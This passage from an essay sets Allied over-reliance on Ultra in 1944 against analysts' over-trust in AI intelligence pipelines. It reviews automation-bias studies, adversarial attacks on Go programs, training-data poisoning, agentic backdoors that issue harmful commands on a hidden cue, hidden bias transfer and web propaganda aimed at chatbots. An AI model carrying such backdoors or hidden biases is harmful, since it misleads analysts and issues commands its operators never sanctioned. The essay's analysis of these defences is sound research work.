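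Neither side quotes an estimate from before 16 December that gives the lack of warning from Ultra as a reason to expect no attack. That proves little, because security rules would have kept such an argument out of any widely circulated paper. Still, the claim that over-reliance on Ultra caused the surprise depends on what people wrote afterwards. Pogue's comparison with the Colmar attack, which was better anticipated, does not settle the question either, because by then the Allies had just been surprised in the Ardennes and were presumably more alert everywhere.

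Cole's explanation, that the Allies judged the enemy by their own intentions, requires fewer assumptions than over-reliance on Ultra. The written estimates show them doing this, and VIII Corps did it without Ultra. Cole could not discuss Ultra, so his account does not rule out that it contributed. He also concluded that the failure was general and that nobody could attribute it to one person or group, which fits badly with any explanation that depends on a source most headquarters never saw.

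Trust in Ultra therefore probably contributed to the surprise by making an existing belief harder to change. Staffs that already thought Germany was too weak to attack could take the lack of an Ultra warning as confirmation and dismiss reports from prisoners and patrols as mistaken. Without Ultra, they would still have had the same ideas about fuel, terrain and Rundstedt.

Williams's mistake about who was in command shows how strong those ideas were. The decrypt of 22 October had already pointed to Hitler's personal interest in the Sixth Panzer Army, so Williams erred by paying too little attention to the Ultra evidence.

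## How analysts and officials come to over-trust an AI pipeline

Bradley relied on several layers of people to tell him what the Germans were doing, and officials who use intelligence today do much the same. *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their "sense-making" to a professional service. With an AI pipeline, the service in turn delegates part of both jobs to software. An official can then be several steps away from the evidence without knowing which steps a person performed.

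### From sensor to briefing

If an armoured brigade moves into a forest, satellites and drones might photograph the area, listening stations might record signals, and a villager might post a video of the tanks. No staff could look through everything collected this way. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, expects its data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to Bredenkamp's statement to a House committee.

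Software therefore filters the material first. NGA's main program for this, Maven, uses computer vision to find objects in images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity" among Maven's functions for military commands. If the model finds the tanks under the trees, an analyst gets an alert and looks at the picture. Otherwise the picture goes into an archive, and probably nobody opens it. This is the first point at which people stop seeing the raw material, including the pictures that would show what the model missed.

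An analyst types a question about the brigade, and a retrieval system searches the archive. Such systems typically rank documents by how well they match the question and pass only the top few to a language model. The villager's video may rank too low to reach the model if its caption doesn't name the brigade. The Pentagon already uses software to search its policy documents. Its digital and AI office, CDAO, says a tool called GAMECHANGER often cuts months of research to hours, and planned to move policy searches to GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools.

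The language model then summarises what the search found. The CIA's OSIRIS platform does this with open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief. If ten reports describe routine movement and one describes bridging equipment, a good summary mentions the equipment so that the analyst can follow it up, but an analyst whose summary omits it has no reason to ask about it.

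AI is also starting to help with the assessment itself. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI "coworkers" would draft key judgements, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence paper, and an analyst who starts from a draft is editing a conclusion rather than forming one. Ellis also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it.

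Finally, the official receives a briefing or a written product. NGA puts a standard notice on AI-generated products so that commanders, the defence secretary and the president know they have "not been touched by human hands", as its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, put it in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The notice is useful, but readers cannot tell from it what the filter discarded.

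Small losses at each stage of the pipeline add up. If filtering, retrieval, summary and drafting each keep 90 per cent of the important facts they receive and drop the rest at random, about 66 per cent reach the briefing (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Hut 3 also left out most of what it had, but its staff had read the decrypts they decided not to send.

### Government use in 2025 and 2026

Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025 (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). By the following March it had more than 30,000, NGA's deputy director told a House subcommittee (Markham, 2026). Markham said automated tools did about 30 per cent of the agency's basic analytic work, and that Maven had cut the time needed to find an object by as much as 80 per cent in some cases. He did not give Maven's detection probability, the share of objects present that it finds. An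 official would need that figure to know how much a lack of alerts should reassure anyone.

A related program, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and operations data for commanders. All US combatant commands use it, and it helped them strike thousands of targets early in the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the goal as a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions and action. He said the system had already replaced "six, eight, ten" others. That saves time, but it also gives staffs fewer chances to notice when systems produce conflicting results.

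General-purpose chatbots have spread even faster. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by the following September, in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Pentagon figures in Fortune (2026). It handles unclassified work, so the number is weak evidence about intelligence analysis, but it shows how quickly officials are getting used to asking a model. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". Pentagon journalist Lopez suggests in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get a first, second and third opinion from Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. But if all three work from the same documents, they can all miss whatever those documents leave out.

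Oversight of AI varies between agencies. NGA has begun accrediting models against common standards and had approved two by May 2025. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, from a freedom of information request, that the British Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI output. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should happen at the same time. This could bring warnings sooner, but it would also remove the pauses in which someone might check one step before the next begins.

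### Wrong answers and missing alarms

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output. In 2003, for example, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

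A person makes an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Allied staffs did this in 1944, to the extent that they took the lack of an Ultra warning as a sign that no attack was coming. This error is harder to catch than acting on a wrong output, because a user can compare an output with other evidence, but a missing alert gives them nothing to question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks have made both kinds of error.

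Reliable systems can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who regularly see a system fail have a reason to keep checking it, but Ultra's readers rarely saw it fail.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

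### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023 preprint; journal version 2024) reports a 2022 survey experiment on security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether pictures showed their own country's military aircraft or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look and some features of the aircraft obscured. In most test rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

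Horowitz and Kahn combined people's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, rising to 25 per cent for those with somewhat higher scores and falling to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to the right level. But these figures count changes to right and wrong answers alike, so they measure reliance rather than error. The estimate for the highest scores is also based on few people, since three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other effects were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch, and harder rounds added 3.5 points.

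Some of the clearest recent evidence on how professionals use language models comes from doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a model's help, using 736 pairs of answers. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6 per cent of the time, though this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 51 to 78 per cent).

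Effort and time pressure affect how much people rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, the AI system's advice influenced final judgements more under time pressure. Military users may have very little time. Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to use Maven to make a thousand targeting decisions in an hour, and he praised a 20-person cell that had matched a cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. If 20 people split those thousand decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

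*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work like their real jobs. This is somewhat reassuring about intelligence analysts, who have expertise and care about the result, although the 46 physicians were also experts and still gave up many right answers.

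All these experiments gave people an answer to accept or reject, so they mainly measured errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure omissions, because people who received no advice could not revise their answers. The evidence for errors of omission, the kind closest to the error of 1944, therefore comes mostly from older forms of automation. Analysts using language models may well make such errors, but these experiments cannot show how often.

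### What an average accuracy figure hides

Suppose an AI system is right in 95 per cent of ordinary cases but only 20 per cent of adversarial ones, where an opponent is trying to hide something from it, and that one case in a hundred is adversarial. These invented numbers illustrate what a user would see over 10,000 cases.

| Kind of case | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
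| Ordinary | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 | 95% |
| Adversarial | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,425 | 575 | 94.25% |

Overall accuracy is less than one percentage point below accuracy on ordinary cases. It would be 94.05 per cent if the system failed every adversarial case and 95.05 per cent if it got them all right, so nobody could tell from the average whether the system was useless or perfect against an opponent.

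Checking a random sample of past results would help little. A reviewer who examined 200 cases would expect only two adversarial ones and would have a 13 per cent chance of finding none. The sample would also contain about ten ordinary errors, so the reviewer would probably conclude that the system made occasional harmless mistakes.

Daily use gives a similar impression. An analyst who checks every output finds an error in about one of every 17 outputs, and an adversarial error in one of every 125. Most checks confirm that the system was right, so checking begins to look like wasted time. To find omissions, the analyst would also have to search the material the filter discarded, which is the work the filter was supposed to save.

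The average can then lead to a serious mistake about a particular threat. Suppose the officer in the earlier arithmetic, who puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, uses the overall accuracy of 94.25 per cent as the detection probability. If the system gives no warning, the officer will lower that estimate to 1.4 per cent. But if the enemy is hiding the attack and the real detection probability is 20 per cent, the chance of an attack is still 16.7 per cent. The system's accuracy can also fall suddenly if an opponent starts a campaign. If half the cases were adversarial, it would be right only 57.5 per cent of the time, even with the same software.

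### Remedies for users and what they cost

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that this reduces over-reliance. However, everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers. Medical evidence suggests that people who answer first can still benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

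An analyst who answers before seeing the AI's answer has to do some of the work the AI was meant to save. This method is also poor at catching omissions if the analyst relies on material the same AI has already filtered. Koch's separate record at Third Army was useful because his staff built it from other sources.

Another remedy is to show users how reliable the system is. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. A matched group of 702 people from the earlier public survey switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets' response was sensible, but they were trusting a description of past testing. Right and wrong advice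 came at random under both descriptions, so the advice was no better when the adviser was described as well tested.

Citations and explanations can also increase over-trust. In the study of 46 physicians, doctors who were wrong adopted the model's right answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. But doctors who were right resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time without a citation and only 35 per cent with one. If the citations caused both changes, they help overall only when cases where the doctor is wrong and the model is right outnumber cases where the doctor is right and the model is wrong by more than about four to three. Someone who deliberately manipulated the model's sources could easily push the ratio below that. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the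 task alone, but can otherwise increase it.

The evidence that training helps comes mainly from comparing the cadets, who study AI and military decision-making, with the matched public group. In the easier rounds, where people could check the picture for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The public did so in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, and found rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Training may explain the gap, but it was not randomly assigned, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

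Wariness does harm if people also ignore good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are probably too high. The public group did 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the easier rounds would have included it. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 trials, which is close to that number, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI gave the same answer as the person's first one. Someone who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as rejecting correct advice.

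When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they failed to take its advice about 36 per cent of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI, and warns that they may make too little use of accurate advice. In the trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone, so adding a human check does not guarantee a better average result.

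Average accuracy can also hide the benefit of a remedy. Suppose training makes analysts warier of the system in the table above, so that they catch half of its 80 adversarial errors but also overrule 1 per cent of its 9,405 correct answers in ordinary cases. They gain 40 right answers and lose 94, so overall accuracy falls from 94.25 to about 93.7 per cent. An agency that judged the training by average accuracy would cancel it, even if one of the 40 errors they caught had hidden an enemy offensive.

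## How an adversary can find and use an AI system's blind spots

A blind spot is a class of inputs or events on which a generally accurate system fails. In practice, an enemy chooses which adversarial cases the system receives and when, so an enemy who finds a blind spot can wait to exploit it until the operation that matters most.

Suppose again that an armoured brigade is moving into a forest. Its commander can withhold the signals the pipeline depends on, as the Germans did with radio silence in the Eifel. He can shape what the sensors pick up so that the software misreads it, as the Germans did when they let the Allies see real tanks near Cologne and mistake them for a defensive reserve. Or he can plant false material in the data the software learns from or retrieves, much as the Germans passed their cover story to the Allies through neutrals and double agents.

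### Withholding signals

Withholding evidence takes the least knowledge of AI, because an enemy needs only a rough idea of what the other side collects. A better model does not help if the evidence never reaches it, so the technical defences are mostly outside the model. An agency can add sensors that fail for different reasons. It can also use software to track how much each source normally delivers and raise an alarm when the volume drops, though the steady radio traffic that Jodl ordered in the Eifel would have defeated that alarm.

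An agency can also estimate its detection probability by hiding its own units during exercises and counting how many the pipeline finds. But even if the pipeline found all of 20 hidden units, its true detection probability could be as low as 86 per cent, since a system with that rate would find 20 in a row about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Raising this lower limit to 95 per cent would take about 60 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to an enemy who hides no better than the agency's own troops.

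### How researchers beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that strong average performance can hide a weakness an opponent can learn to exploit comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

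The attacker trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs normally do, and learned only from its own side of each game. It could make only legal moves. It could give KataGo's neural network any position and see the response, but it had no access to the network's internal values. It started with random play against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

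The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. The researchers then added a rule against early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe, and then captured the ring. This attacker needed much more training than the first, about 14 per cent as much as KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped only somewhat.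 At ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat, so KataGo's record against strong opponents didn't reveal the problem. KataGo's own estimates didn't either. They typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited this weakness.

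### How the Go defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 an updated version could beat the original attacker in every game of a 50-game test, even with little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 steps.

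In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

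| Defended program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more of this training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program using a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker, with less than 5 per cent as much training as the nine-round program, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took few resources. But the defences did not generalise to new attacks. One new attacker found an unrelated trick, while most won with another version of the ring, which a human novice can easily learn to avoid once it is explained.

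Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. In the nine-round experiment, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

It should have been easy to build a robust Go program, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the programs play far better than people. But the weakness may come partly from self-play, which most other AI systems do not rely on. The results are also dated, since the newest program tested is from May 2024. Experiments on language models in 2026 still found hidden weaknesses that ordinary performance tests miss, although researchers had deliberately planted them through the training data.

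### Planting material in training data

Language models learn mainly from text that developers collect from the public web, so an adversary can publish text there in the hope that it becomes training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this data, which would make large models hard to poison. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

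Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). In the training data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

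Gibberish is simple to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour through the whole training process. They planted text in the initial training data of three models, making up 0.1 per cent of that data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each model 32 attempts at each test request containing an ordinary-looking cue. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued a harmful command at least once on 92.7 per cent of the requests, and the two smaller models did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent.

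Without the cue, the models almost never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. An agency that judged them by average accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Hu and colleagues planted roughly half a million documents to get their main result. In a separate test with a less effective cue, they cut the number to 2,500, and the share of requests that produced the command fell from 20 to 1.4 per cent. The often-quoted figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to this behaviour.

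An attacker also has to get documents past the developers' filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would reach a training set, simulating the posts to avoid harming real websites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 72 per cent of the simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering, for an overall chance of about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and nearly 400 million to place half a million. A state with its own websites would not depend on comment sections, though the filters would still remove some of its text.

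Graf and colleagues also planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. With planted text at 0.1 per cent of the data, their largest model favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Later training on clean conversations cut the difference to 2.6 points, and larger models generally lost more of the planted preference. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The results may differ because clean conversations can correct a general opinion but seldom contain the cue for a hidden command.

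An enemy preparing an attack would probably want a model to overlook something, but none of these experiments tried to make one do so. They show that planted behaviour can survive training and go undetected in ordinary tests, but not how many documents it would take to make a model ignore a particular division.

The 2026 survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes defenses against poisoning that remove suspicious data before training, limit its influence during training, or look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. Filtering is difficult when the planted text reads like ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues found that having software rewrite the training text removed cruder kinds of poison but left about two thirds of planted false beliefs intact.

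In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a model with a hidden bias in favour of a subject, such as the United Kingdom, to write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that referred to the subject and trained other models on the rest. Those models developed the same bias. The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including giving a filtering model a full description of the attack and having a model paraphrase every answer. None reliably stopped the effect. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the bias, but did worse when it appeared only after a password.

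The main tests also favored the attacker, because every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned ones, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An agency that uses several independent suppliers of training data would therefore be harder to attack in this way.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, whatever caused them. This is a sensible way to stop a harmful command, but it is less useful for an AI analyst, whose harmful output might be a summary with one sentence missing.

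### The dispute over the Pravda network

A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat planted text that it never saw in training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), another survey, cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question gave the attacker the desired answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker had chosen the questions in advance, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what an analyst will ask.

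Researchers disagree about whether Russia has managed something similar on the open web. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) recounts. The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

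Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions repeatedly to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent linked to a Pravda site. They attribute the links to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that successful Russian manipulation would have produced links in answers to many kinds of question, but the links appeared only when the question was very specific.

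Alyukov and colleagues have thin evidence for this pattern. Ten of the 13 questions were specific, and all 34 links appeared in the 320 answers to them. The 96 answers to broader questions contained none, but they covered only three claims. Their argument also depends on a manipulator trying to influence answers on every topic. A sensible manipulator would concentrate on topics that others had written little about, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void deliberately.

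Studies in 2026 found higher rates. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one answer in six supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without naming their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little mainstream coverage. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 per cent of 128 answers each.

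These rates measure different things, and they depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose. An ordinary user would rarely ask the kind of question that GDI asked, but an intelligence analyst might do so every day, because analysts ask about subjects that newspapers do not cover, such as the movements of a military unit near a small town.

The evidence of intent is also better than it was in 2025. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through imitation encyclopedias, news sites and think tanks, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three sites about Armenia went online before the hosting company blocked them. The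 documents do not concern the Pravda network, and the plans do not prove that chatbots repeated the material.

Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate manipulation as separate causes of different failures, but an adversary can also use a data void to manipulate a system's answers. It is still unproven that Pravda has changed what models learn in training. A link to a Pravda page in an answer shows only that the search found the page.

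GDI proposes a regularly updated list of hostile state sites for chatbots to exclude. The list would block known sites, but not a new encyclopedia that nobody has yet traced to Moscow. Chatbots can also warn users about a source in their answers, but they do so unevenly. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 30 answers linked to Pravda without endorsing the claim. About a third presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, and only one identified it as a source of disinformation. An agency could restrict retrieval to sources it trusts, but it might then miss the villager's video of the tanks.

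### What an attacker needs

To find a weakness as Wang and colleagues did, an attacker needs access to the target model or a similar one, a way to tell whether each attempt worked, and control over some of the model's inputs. Their program had all three. It could query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as needed, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. The Germans could not rehearse their deception against Allied intelligence staffs, but they did get some feedback from American radio traffic, which showed that no reinforcements were moving to the Ardennes.

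An adversary can rehearse a deception much more easily when its target uses a widely available model. Pentagon staff use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and a foreign intelligence service can subscribe to public versions of all three. It can then privately test misleading reports or images until the model misreads one, without any feedback from the real target. The trick might not work on the real system, because the government's versions may differ from the public ones and an agency adds its own data and filters.

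In Go, some of the attacker's advantage did carry over to other programs. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. Those rates are low, but an amateur-level player should have won none. People adapted the attack far more successfully than the software did. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help.

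Using several different models is therefore only a partial defence. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against Tseng and colleagues' vision-transformer program. After further training, it won 78 per cent against a version of the program that used much more search. An adversary would have to repeat some of the work for each model.

An attacker can plant text in training data without access to the model. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or its later training. Such an attacker can affect many models, because many developers draw on the same sources. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in one major open training set and all of those in two others. However, the attacker has little control over the result and may wait a long time to learn whether the planting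 worked.

Frequent updates can spoil an attack rehearsed on an older version. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly on later ones, and their best attacker needed about 1,155 more days of processor time to recover after KataGo's developers changed its training. But each update also makes the agency's own tests out of date, so the agency has to measure the new model's detection probability again.

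## Whether AI-assisted analysis would have seen the attack coming

If Eisenhower's headquarters had given a modern language model every decrypt, air report, prisoner's statement and lower-level summary it held in December 1944, the model could have reread all of them each time something new arrived. No officer could have done that, since Hut 3 alone had sent thousands of signals about the western front that autumn.

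### What a system could have added

AI would probably have helped most by combining scattered reports. Software that plotted every place name in the decrypts would have shown by early December where Army Group B was requesting reconnaissance, even if nobody had thought to ask for a map.

Software could also have kept better track of German divisions. In December, three American headquarters put the Sixth Panzer Army in three different places. A database with the date and source of each unit's last confirmed position would have made it obvious that nobody knew where the army was. It might have caught SHAEF's mistake in assuming that departures from the Eifel balanced arrivals, because a division that had left should have turned up somewhere else.

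An AI system could have kept a German offensive among its hypotheses and compared each new report with it. Most reports were consistent with either attack or defence, but the system would have grouped the few that pointed more clearly to an attack, such as the one about bridging equipment near Bitburg.

But the system would also have read the staffs' summaries, which repeated the same mistakes about fuel and Rundstedt. A model that counted each repetition as an independent judgement would have become more confident in a wrong theory.

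### What it could not have changed

No system could have read orders that the Germans never sent by radio, and the decrypts contained no usable date. A good forecast on 14 December might have given a substantial chance of a large attack in the west within weeks, with the Ardennes as one of several likely places.

A system at Bradley's headquarters also could not have used reports that never arrived, such as Captain Soya's and most of the warnings from VIII Corps. A direct link from every company to a central system would have helped, but that would have improved communications more than analysis. The secrecy rules would have stopped the system from sending Middleton any conclusion based on Ultra.

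Strong had mentioned the Ardennes to Bradley in person without changing his mind, and a computer's estimate of, say, a 40 per cent chance of attack would probably not have changed it either. The estimate might have justified a smaller precaution, though, such as a few more reconnaissance flights opposite VIII Corps, which would have taken very little away from the planned offensives.

### Noticing what is missing

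An analyst in 1944 had to notice what had gone quiet, and language models were at first poor at similar tasks. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and lists of changes to computer code. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines, gave the models both versions and asked what was missing. The best average score was 71.2 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrong answers. When the researchers instead inserted lines that did not belong, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

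Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to link pieces of text, because a gap gives it nothing to link to. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7 per cent on average. Newer models do better on the easier material. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but at most 44.7 on code changes. That model is well behind the best models of late 2026.

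An intelligence officer's task is harder because there is no complete original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to real work. The researchers removed one fact from some notes of medical consultations, added or altered a fact in others, and asked AI judges to score each note against the transcript. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note below its correct version in 79 to 94 per cent of cases when a fact had been added or altered, and in 50 to 63 per cent when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

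Rewording the question did not help much. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, missing nearly two thirds of them, and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete notes.

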